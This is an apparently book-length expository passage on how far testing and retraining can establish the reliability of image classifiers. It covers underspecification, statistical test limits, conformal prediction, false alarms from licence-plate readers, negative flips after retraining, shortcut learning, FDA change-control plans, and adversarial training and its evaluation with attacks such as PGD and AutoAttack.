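Even a perfectly conducted test may not show which of several very different networks a developer has. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same images with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights. They tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet images, heavily corrupted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

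| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but on pixelated images, a network two standard deviations above the average was nearly 10 percentage points more accurate than a network two standard deviations below it. Accuracy on the standard test barely predicted which network would do better on the corrupted images.

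D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out images but follow different rules. The training images don't favour any of these rules over the others, so the random seed determines which one a network learns. The shortcuts in the pneumonia study were different, because relying on the hospital improved predictions on the training images.

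The size of the problem depends on the change. On ObjectNet, average accuracy varied by a fraction of a point between networks, but two of them gave different labels to 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet. Some of these disagreements were between two wrong labels, since the networks mislabeled about three quarters of the ObjectNet images. A larger network trained on a much bigger dataset was more accurate and more consistent, but two copies of it still disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet images.

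The same thing happened with medical images. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again varying only the random start of the last stage of training. The networks' scores differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two networks with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the fifth. Only 287 images came from the fifth type, but the researchers judged that the small number was unlikely to explain the wider spread.

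An upper bound on the error rate would have been equally valid for each of these networks, so it would not have helped in choosing between them. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which measure the specific behaviour the user needs, such as accuracy with a new camera or on each skin type. These tests can distinguish between the networks, but only for changes that somebody has thought of.

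### When failures must be extremely rare

For safety-critical equipment, the number of tests becomes impractical even if every assumption holds. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. The average time to failure is then about 10 billion hours. They calculate how long engineers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure:

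| Copies running at the same time | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

For a program that handles ten inputs a second, the same requirement allows about 2.8 failures per million billion inputs.

A classifier can sort stored images much faster than a camera takes them, so this objection needs some adjustment. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that slow systems are easier to test. A system that receives one input a day in use but can be tested on ten a second would need only 1.32 years of testing. They add that someone must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For image classifiers, this is usually the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point about simulation in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computers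 now allow enormous numbers of simulated tests, but confidence in the result depends on whether the simulator and the answer key can be trusted.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Traffic accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A large commercial fleet can cover the distance much faster, but by then the public is already sharing the road with it. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, because otherwise the early miles would be evidence about a different version.

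Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier opinion about its failure rate. With their way of representing complete ignorance, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

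After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore one half. The same formula applies to images. A classifier that has labelled 10,000 independent images correctly has an even chance of making an error in the next 10,000. Its chance of making no errors is as high as 99% only for about the next 100 images.

The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence that the user needs. Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed numerical limit, but in 2011 they replied that they had not set one. If a classifier may be wrong once in a thousand images, for example, 3,000 representative test images without an error are enough to show with about 95% confidence that it meets that requirement.

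### Adding other evidence to the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know, for example, that its design is simple, that similar systems have worked well, or that a mathematical proof covers part of it. Bayes' theorem can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires assigning a probability to every possible error rate, which few people can do honestly.

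Zhao and colleagues ask for less. The assessor states only a target rate ε and a confidence θ that the system meets it. Many complete sets of probabilities fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion. If the test had no errors, the pessimistic choice puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the required rate p. The confidence that the system meets the requirement after n images is then

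θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose that a classifier must err on fewer than one image in a million, and its developers were aiming for one in 100 million. To end with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement, they need this many images without an error:

| Confidence before the test that the target was met | Error-free images needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5.2 million |
| 50% | about 3.0 million |
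| 90% | about 755,000 |

With strong prior confidence, this cautious method requires only a quarter of the testing that the rule of three does, but with weak confidence it requires more. A single error would also be strong evidence against the developers' belief, because an error on any given image is 100 times as likely at a rate of one in a million as at a rate of one in 100 million.

The source of the 90% therefore matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers can't yet prove the design of a machine-learning system correct as a whole. They rely instead on simpler safety systems around it, such as one that stops a car, which engineers can check by conventional means. A classifier without such a system gives engineers less basis for the 90%.

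A good record with earlier products helps only modestly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which would be enough for the last row of the table. But each success would have to be a network known to err less than once in 100 million images, and showing that for one network by testing alone takes 300 million images without an error. Zhao and colleagues accept that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify.

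### An average and a worst case

RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their resistance to attack, includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for comparison. Its accuracy is 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% when an attack may shift each pixel value by up to 8/255.

These figures don't contradict each other. The network made 522 errors on 10,000 test images, so the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 5.6%, and that bound is correct for unaltered images from the same source. The two measures are averages of different things:

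error rate = average over D of 1[f(x) ≠ y]

robust error rate = average over D of the largest value of 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y] for any change δ within the budget

The second formula counts an image as an error if even one permitted change makes the network fail. A random sample of photographs contains practically none of these changes, so a larger sample only measures clean accuracy more precisely. Testing on 10 million images instead of 10,000 would measure it to within a few hundredths of a percentage point but still not detect the 0%.

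An attacker doesn't choose images at random from D and can reuse an altered image that fools the classifier. An error rate of one in a million random images therefore doesn't limit how many errors an attacker can cause. Developers can include attacks in their tests, but if those attacks fail, a better one may still succeed.

### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

A bound on the error rate applies to all images together and gives no help with a particular doubtful one. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed, returns a set of labels for each image instead of a single label, and makes the set large enough to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. It works with any trained classifier:

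1. Take 999 labelled images that played no part in training. For each, calculate a score of 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct class. A high score means that the network did badly.
2. Put the scores in order. For 95% coverage, take the 950th smallest as the threshold. In general, for n images and a permitted failure rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new image, calculate the same score for every class, and return all the classes whose score is no higher than the threshold.

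If the threshold is 0.97, every class with at least 3% confidence goes into the set. The network gave the cat photograph 94.6% for fox, 4.7% for cat and 0.6% for dog, so the method returns "fox or cat". The set contains the right answer, although the network's top prediction was wrong.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the correct class. This guarantee doesn't require the network to be good or its confidences to be calibrated, but a poor network produces larger, less useful sets.

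The guarantee holds under much the same conditions as the error bound. The labels must be correct, the network must be fixed, and the new images must come from the same source as the old ones. If the correct class is not on the list, no set can contain it. Deliberately altered images also break the guarantee, because an attacker can push the correct class above the threshold.

The 95% coverage, like calibration, is an average over images, so it can be far lower for one kind of photograph. A developer can set a separate threshold for each class, but this takes many more images. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, and 99% coverage would require the 51st smallest of 50 scores. Since that score doesn't exist, every class would have to go into every set. The 95% is also an average over possible choices of the 999 images. For any one choice, the long-run coverage will usually be between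 about 93.6% and 96.4%.

### Rare targets and false alarms

A low error rate can also mislead when the target is rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million camera-trap photographs show a lynx, and that a classifier detects 99% of the lynxes and wrongly reports a lynx in 1% of the other photographs. It labels 99% of the photographs correctly, but a program that never reported a lynx would label 99.99% correctly. The classifier finds 99 lynxes and raises 9,999 false alarms, so 99% of its reports are wrong.

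In general, if a share π of the images show the target, the classifier detects a share s of them, and it raises a false alarm on a share f of the rest, then the share of alarms that are correct is

πs ÷ [πs + (1 − π)f]

For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. A test on equal numbers of photographs with and without lynxes would not reveal the problem, because 99% of its alarms would be correct.

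Licence-plate readers, which alert the police when a passing car's plate matches a list of wanted vehicles, have this problem in practice. The Roseville Police Department in California reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads. None led to a stop or an arrest, because officers must check the plate themselves before acting.

Carscoops (2026), using records obtained by Business Insider, says the alerts occurred in 2023 and 2024 and attributes the errors to similar-looking characters and blurred images, among other causes. Flock Safety, which supplies the cameras, blames an unusual installation. Roseville had asked for cameras that faced the rear of the cars and were mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends, and it was using older hardware.

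Misread plates only partly explain the wrong alerts. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that Flock has at various times claimed an accuracy of 93% to 99%. If that means the share of all plates read correctly, 71% of alerts could still be wrong. Very few passing cars are wanted, so even rare misreads that match the list of wanted plates can outnumber the correct alerts.

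The police department doesn't give the number of plates scanned, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the 71% is due to rarity. If the cameras had scanned 10 million plates, for example, there would have been about one false alert per 10,000 scans and one correct alert per 24,000. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) reports about 20 billion vehicle scans a month across Flock's whole network. At that scale, one false alert per million scans would mean 20,000 false alerts a month.

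The errors in Roseville were not independent either. TechSpot reports that the cameras misread one driver's plate at least six times, each time reading a 9 as an 8. An error rate averaged over all passing cars greatly understates the risk to that driver, whose plate can set off the same false alert whenever it passes a camera.

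## What retraining can and cannot repair

When a camera misreads the 9 on one driver's plate in six images, the obvious repair is to add those images to the training set with the right label and train the network further. The network will then usually read those six images correctly. It is less certain to read other plates with a 9 correctly, and that depends a great deal on which images the developer adds.

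### Where the new images come from

The simplest kind of retraining uses more images from the same source. More examples can help the network learn weaker patterns and make individual photographs harder to memorise, so its average error on similar images usually falls. But the patterns in the images stay the same. If 95% of fox photographs show woodland, doubling the collection doubles the number that show foxes elsewhere but leaves their share at 5%, so woodland remains as good a clue as before.

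Adding training images from new conditions, such as another camera or season, changes which patterns predict the label. A clue that worked only in the old setting now lowers the loss by less. But the new images can also introduce a new shortcut. In the pneumonia study, adding images from a second hospital allowed the networks to use the hospital an image came from to predict its label.

A developer can also collect images that the network got wrong in use. This finds rare cases much faster than random collection, but it distorts the proportions of the classes. Suppose the training images from woodland show 900 foxes and 100 cats, and the developer adds 800 woodland cats that the network had called foxes. The collection now has equal numbers of each, though foxes still outnumber cats nine to one in the woods. For the blurred animal from the earlier example, the retrained network would favour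 "cat" with 80% confidence, even though 69% of such images from the woods show foxes. The developer can correct for this by giving the added images less weight, but those images then do less to repair the network's errors.

### Why correcting one image need not correct its kind

The last layer of a network describes each image with a list of numbers, its features, and computes every class score as a weighted sum of them. A training step on a misread cat adds a multiple of that image's features to the weights for "cat" and subtracts nearly the same multiple from those for "fox". If x is the feature list of the repaired image and x′ that of another, the step changes cat's lead on the other image by this fraction of the change on the first:

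overlap = (x · x′) ÷ (x · x)

Suppose the repair turns a three-point lead for fox into a three-point lead for cat, a shift of six points. Its effect on three other images, all of which had a three-point lead for fox, could be:

| Other image | Overlap | Cat's lead after the repair | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same cat a moment later | 0.9 | +2.4 | cat (corrected) |
| A different cat in woodland | 0.3 | −1.2 | fox (still wrong) |
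| A fox in a similar pose | 0.6 | +0.6 | cat (newly wrong) |

This arithmetic is only approximate for a deep network, because further training also changes the features. But it explains why a repair can fail to correct an image that a person would put in the same group, and why it can cause an error on an image that was classified correctly before. Training on many different woodland cats works better, because the features they share add up while the features particular to each image mostly cancel.

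### New shapes and new colours

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured how far one such repair generalizes. They covered photographs with semi-transparent grids of coloured polygons, similar to the overlays in some websites' CAPTCHA puzzles. They then trained three ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks for three more passes, with a grid on half of the images. The first network saw triangles in one colour scheme, the second saw the same triangles in two schemes, and the third saw random shapes in both. The researchers chose the grids in advance, whereas adversarial training computes each change to fool the current network.

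The attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled images that a network mislabels once the grid is added. An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabelled 38.7% of images with a grid of pentagons and 46.8% with a grid of 20-sided polygons. All three retrained networks stayed below 16% on both, though the first two had been retrained only on triangles. Rotating the grid or making it more opaque also did little harm. A new colour scheme raised the rate for all three, most of all for the network trained on a single scheme. When the shapes, their arrangement and the colours were all new, the network trained on random grids did best, by a margin of 18%.

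The most impressive result comes from a ten-class test with a dense grid of hexagons, in colours that the retrained network had seen:

| Who labelled the images | No grid | Faint grid | Medium grid | Strong grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50 retrained on faint triangles | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |

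The human figures are rough because six people labelled 25 photographs at each level. Even so, brief retraining brought an old network close to human accuracy on a stronger and different grid. The retrained networks scored between 75% and 77% on unaltered ImageNet photographs, while the study's ordinary ResNet-50 scored 80.0%, so retraining may have lowered accuracy by a few points.

The failure with new colours shows how hard it is to predict which variations of a problem a network will handle. To a person, a green grid and a red grid pose the same problem. A developer who had tested only new shapes would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned to handle grids in general.

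### What ten times the data buys

Zimmerli and colleagues also compared 36 existing networks, trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They averaged the attack success rate over six groups of changes: shifts in colour and brightness, two families of grids, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions. The fitted line for data was

attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

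The rate is about 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times the data and 13.4 points lower with ten times the model size. Over the whole range of collections, the line for data falls from about 36% to 23%.

Larger networks usually get more training images, so part of the apparent benefit of data comes from size. When the researchers estimated both effects together, ten times the data was associated with an improvement of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for ten times the size. That probably understates the benefit of data, because the 36 networks also differ in design and in the quality of their images. Two versions of a network called BEiTv2 allow a closer comparison. The version with extra training on a collection about 12 times as large had an average rate of 20.1%, compared with 25.4% for the other.

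The benefit of the extra training varied widely. It cut BEiTv2's failure rate from 61.1% to 23.9% with noise as the background, but on the dense hexagon grid the rate went from 68.7% to 69.0%. Choosing images well can also matter more than having many. DINOv2-G, the best of the 36 networks, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed on 10.3%. Two SigLIP networks trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but didn't match it. By extrapolation, even collections not downloaded in bulk from the web would need about 263 trillion images to bring the failure rate to zero. The image changes tested were all visible and designed without access to the networks, so the trend may not hold for attacks that use a network's gradients.

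### Removing failures one at a time

If a large collection doesn't contain the right images, a developer can keep testing until the classifier fails, repair it and test again. Butler and Finelli examined this procedure for conventional software, using an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was out, on 10.7% after the second, on 0.26% after the third and on 0.077% after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates gives

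ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415 × n

where n is the number of bugs removed and p is the chance of failure per input. Each removal divides the failure rate by about 4.1, which looks like rapid progress. Meeting the one-in-a-billion requirement for a ten-hour mission, at ten inputs a second, takes 23 removals on the fitted line. But the 23rd bug causes a failure only about once in 107 trillion inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it takes about 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug takes between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

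The line makes the program look better than the later removals suggest. From the third removal to the sixth, the failure rate fell by a factor of only about 1.5 each time, and at that pace the program would need about 65 more removals. The conclusion hardly depends on the fit, though. However many bugs there are, the last one to remove must cause failures a little more often than the target allows, so finding it takes nearly as many inputs as the target implies.

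This part of the argument also applies to networks, because each round of failures is rarer than the last and finding it requires searching through more images. Less demanding targets are achievable. On the same fitted line, reaching one failure in a million requires removing nine bugs, the last of which appears after about 270,000 inputs.

Retraining a network differs from repairing ordinary software. A programmer finds the faulty lines and changes them, and can often explain why the fault won't return. A network has no separate bug behind each error. One retraining run adjusts all the weights and can correct errors on thousands of images at once, including many that nobody had collected, so progress can be far faster than fixing one fault at a time. It can also introduce errors on images that the network used to classify correctly. A network's growth curve may therefore turn upwards as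 errors increase, and extrapolating it to an untested version is even riskier than for ordinary software.

### The case for collecting failures continuously

The best argument for retraining is that a few common kinds of failure often cause most of the errors. Suppose a classifier has ten kinds of failure that each affect one image in 1,000, and 1,000 rarer kinds that each affect one in a million. Its error rate is 1.1%. A busy system can gather 100,000 images in a day of use, and each common kind of failure will affect about 100 of them. If retraining on those examples repairs all ten common kinds, the error rate falls to 0.1%.

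These examples come from the conditions of use, so they suit the job better than another million photographs from the web. If a camera is replaced or winter comes, the new failures show up in the next round, but a validation result from the summer doesn't reflect them. The repair can be large; in the hexagon results, errors on the strong grid fell from 73.8% to 12.8%. A user who can tolerate one error in 1,000 may not need anything more elaborate.

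Progress then slows. The same 100,000 images contain only about 95 of the 1,000 rare kinds, nearly always as a single example. Collecting 100 examples of each would take about 100 million images. Someone must also notice the failures. A police officer who checks a plate discovers a false alert, but nobody checks the cars that set off no alert, so the collection will contain few wanted cars that the system missed.

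Zimmerli and colleagues did not follow their networks through further rounds, so their experiment can't show whether such a repair lasts. The most convincing evidence would be a record of one classifier over several years, with each version tested on newly sampled images and both new and corrected errors counted.

### New errors on old images

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) counted the errors that retraining fixed and those it introduced. They trained a network on half of ImageNet's training images, then trained it further on all of them. Its error rate on the 50,000 validation images fell from 28.58% to 24.92%. The retrained network corrected about 3,470 errors but mislabelled 1,640 images that it had previously labelled correctly, or about one for every two corrections. Yan and colleagues call these new errors negative flips.

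Starting again from random weights lowered the error rate further, to 23.65%. The paper lists 3.98% of the images as negative flips for this run, though another figure in the same row implies about 3.3%. Some flips occur even without new images. Two networks with the same design and training images but different starting weights both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the validation images.

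Adding classes causes more errors on the old images. When a network with 500 classes learned 500 more, 7.96% of the images from the original classes went from correctly to incorrectly classified, and the error rate on those classes rose from 19.30% to 25.31%. Some of this is unavoidable, since the network now has about twice as many possible wrong answers. But a developer who adds "fox" to CIFAR-10's classes should expect the new network to misclassify some cats and dogs that the old one got right.

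A negative flip, where the new version of a classifier gets wrong a case the old one got right, can do more harm than an error both versions make. People who work with a classifier learn where it fails and check those cases, and other software may rely on its old answers. A radiologist who has learned to trust a program on one kind of scan gets no warning that the new version is worse at reading it.

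Developers can reduce the number of negative flips, though none of the methods described here eliminated them. Giving more weight to images that the old network got right helped only a little. Yan and colleagues had more success with focal distillation, which penalises the new network when its raw scores differ from the old network's, with six times the penalty on images that the old one labelled correctly. For a network trained twice on the same images, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks cut negative flips to 1.70% and also improved accuracy, but it takes 16 times as much computation as running one.

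### Shortcuts that replace one another

Retraining can also remove one shortcut and strengthen another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) made pictures for the task of telling city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Two clues predicted the label. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. An object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched the type in 95% of them. Both clues were misleading in only 0.25% of the images.

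Standard training gave 97.6% accuracy on images with the usual proportions. The table shows how accuracy changed when one or both clues pointed to the wrong answer. In three rows, the developers also had labels for the background, the object or both, and used the same method to make the network ignore what they had labelled.

| Training | Usual images | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
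|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 points | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| With background labels | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| With object labels | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| With both | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

Suppressing the background more than doubled the harm from a misleading object, and suppressing the object also increased the harm from a misleading background. This is probably because training does little to strengthen other clues when the background already gives the right answer with high confidence. Without the background, the loss rises, and training strengthens whatever still predicts the label, whether that is the shape of the car or the cow beside it. Suppressing the background was still worthwhile for the hardest images, where the drop in accuracy shrank from 69.2 points to 25.2.

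Methods that try to discover the shortcut automatically had the same problem. After one pass through the training images, the standard network's answers depended mostly on the background, but after two they depended on the object just as much. A method that searched for the shortcut after the first pass reduced the effect of the background and increased that of the object. When the search came after the second pass, the method reduced the effect of the object and increased that of the background.

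Li and colleagues found a real example in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the last layer on photographs with altered textures made the network rely less on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. The class has only 50 validation images, so this increase amounts to three images. The evidence that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another is therefore much stronger for the artificial cars than for ImageNet.

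The researchers' remedy trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut, along with a small classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. On the cars, it kept 96.7% accuracy on usual images and lost only 5.9 points when both clues were misleading. But the developer has to know the shortcuts beforehand, and nobody had listed watermarks as one until someone noticed the problem with the cartons.

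### Why a retrained network needs a new test

An error bound applies to one fixed network, and retraining produces a different network. Reusing the old test images is safe only if they did not influence the changes. Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images, and the developer trains it on those 100 until it classifies them all correctly. A second test on the same images shows no errors, which would normally mean an error rate below 0.03%, but the true rate could still be close to 1%.

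Each time developers reuse a test set to check a retrained version, they raise the chance that a faulty version passes, even if they never train on the test images. Suppose a classifier is allowed at most one error per 1,000 images, and the developer releases the first version that labels 3,000 test images without a mistake. A version that just misses the requirement has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If 20 such versions take the test and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Retrained versions share many errors, so the real chance would be lower than 64%, but still higher than 5%.

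The developer can allow for this by planning for 20 attempts and limiting each one to a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, which takes about 6,000 images instead of 3,000. This works only if the developer learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. A developer who looks at the misread images and chooses the next training images accordingly is fitting the network to the test, and the calculation no longer applies. Reusing a test may do only limited harm when people use it just to compare networks. Researchers had reused ImageNet's test images heavily for years, yet networks ranked in nearly the same order on the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected.

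Comparing a network before and after retraining requires labelling only the new test images on which the two versions disagree. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the image doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. If they disagree on 500 of 10,000 new photographs, labelling those 500 is enough to measure whether retraining helped and how many new errors it caused. Finding the errors that both versions share still requires a full test.

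### Planned changes to medical devices

These problems arise in medicine when a regulator approves one version of a device and the manufacturer wants to keep improving it. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The current rules are in the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

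In a plan's three parts, the manufacturer describes the specific changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The 2024 edition of FDA's guidance divides the second part into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. According to the FDA Law Blog, manufacturers should state how they will obtain and use training, tuning and test data for each change. Many programmers call tuning data a validation set. They use these images to adjust a network during development, so a good result on them does not count as an independent test.

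This arrangement deals with some of the trouble described above, because a manufacturer that fixes its test and pass mark before retraining can't lower the standard after seeing the results. The guidance is not binding, however, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission. A plan suits foreseeable changes, such as retraining on images from another scanner. It is less helpful for a failure that nobody anticipated, because the repair may fall outside the changes that the FDA reviewed.

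Regulators are still developing the rules. An international forum of medical device regulators issued its own guidance on such plans for software in 2026, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

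## Training for robustness and proving it

A developer who retrains a classifier on its failures usually has to wait for them to turn up. In adversarial training, a program searches at every step for a small change to an image that makes the current network mislabel it, then trains the network on the altered image with the correct label. This takes retraining to its limit, because the network keeps getting new failures to train on until the search finds no more.

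### Training on the worst change

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss that any permitted change can cause:

minimise over the weights w: average over images (x, y) of [maximum over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_w(x + δ), y)]

Here x is an image, y is its label, δ is the change and ε is the perturbation budget. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a version of the fast gradient sign method that takes several small steps instead of one. In work on CIFAR-10 by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the budget is 8/255 and one training step goes like this:

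1. Take a training photograph, say of a cat, and change every pixel value by a random amount of up to 8/255.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Wherever the total change now exceeds 8/255, cut it back to 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has had ten moves.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps the label "cat".

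Suppose the network gives the unaltered photograph raw scores of 7 for cat, 4 for fox and 2 for dog. The label is right and the loss is only 0.055, so ordinary training would hardly adjust the weights. If the ten moves swap the scores for cat and fox, the loss rises to about 3.1, and the push to raise the cat score becomes nearly 18 times as strong. The weights are different on the next pass through the collection, so the program has to search again for a change to the same photograph.

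Step 5 is the basic version. Bartoldson and colleagues use a common variant called TRADES, which combines the ordinary loss on the unaltered photograph with a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the altered and unaltered versions. This helps preserve clean accuracy.

The ten moves make each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also needs many more images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe a problem called robust overfitting, in which resistance to attack on test images gets worse while the loss on training images keeps falling. The most effective remedy so far is to train on artificial photographs from a diffusion model, a program that makes new images by gradually removing noise. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs of its own, but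 the strongest networks train on hundreds of millions of artificial ones:

| Network | Artificial training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.6% | 55.3% | Huang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% | Huang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% | Huang and colleagues |
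| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% | Huang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% | Bartoldson and colleagues |

The networks also differ in size and length of training, so the extra images don't account for all of the improvement. But the networks in the second and third rows have the same design, and the larger collection and longer training added about four points of robust accuracy between them.

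### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require finding the worst permitted change to every test image, the same maximum that nobody can calculate during training. Researchers instead attack the images and count how many keep the right label. One successful attack proves that an image is not robust. An image that keeps its label might still lose it under a better attack, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low.

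A developer can easily make an attack fail without making the network any safer, for example by multiplying all the raw scores by 100. The order of the scores stays the same, so the network gives every image the same label as before and is exactly as easy to fool. But cat's three-point lead over fox is now 300 points, and fox's share after softmax is about e^−300, which a computer's usual number format rounds to zero. The confidence in "cat" is then exactly 1 and the slope of the loss is exactly 0, so PGD has no direction to move in and the measured robust accuracy goes up.

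Researchers call this gradient masking. It can also happen by accident, and *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) lists several forms. Some defences include a step with no usable slope, such as rounding the pixel values. Others add randomness, so the slope changes each time it is calculated. Still others make the slopes extremely small or large.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, reduces this risk by combining four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual loss. The other aims at particular wrong classes, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't affect it because its loss is based on ratios of score differences. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack,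 uses trial and error and needs no slopes. An image counts as robust only if it keeps its correct label under all four.

RobustBench, the public ranking, uses AutoAttack as its main test. According to Huang and colleagues, RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or on an optimisation loop when they classify an image, because attacks designed for such defences have often broken them.

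### Defences that later attacks broke

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers used a few general techniques to break six of those completely and one partially. If a defence contained a step without a usable gradient, they calculated the gradient as if a smooth step had replaced it. If a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

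Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke 13 more published defences, even though the original papers had generally tried adaptive attacks. A developer who has spent months building a defence may not be the best person to find its weakness, and if their adaptive attack is weak, its failure is not good evidence that the defence is robust.

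In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence designed around the goal of the standard attacks. It gives a network a second, "dummy" output for every class. The network learns to give an unaltered cat photograph its highest score for "cat" and an attacked one its highest score for "dummy cat". The program then reports either result as "cat".

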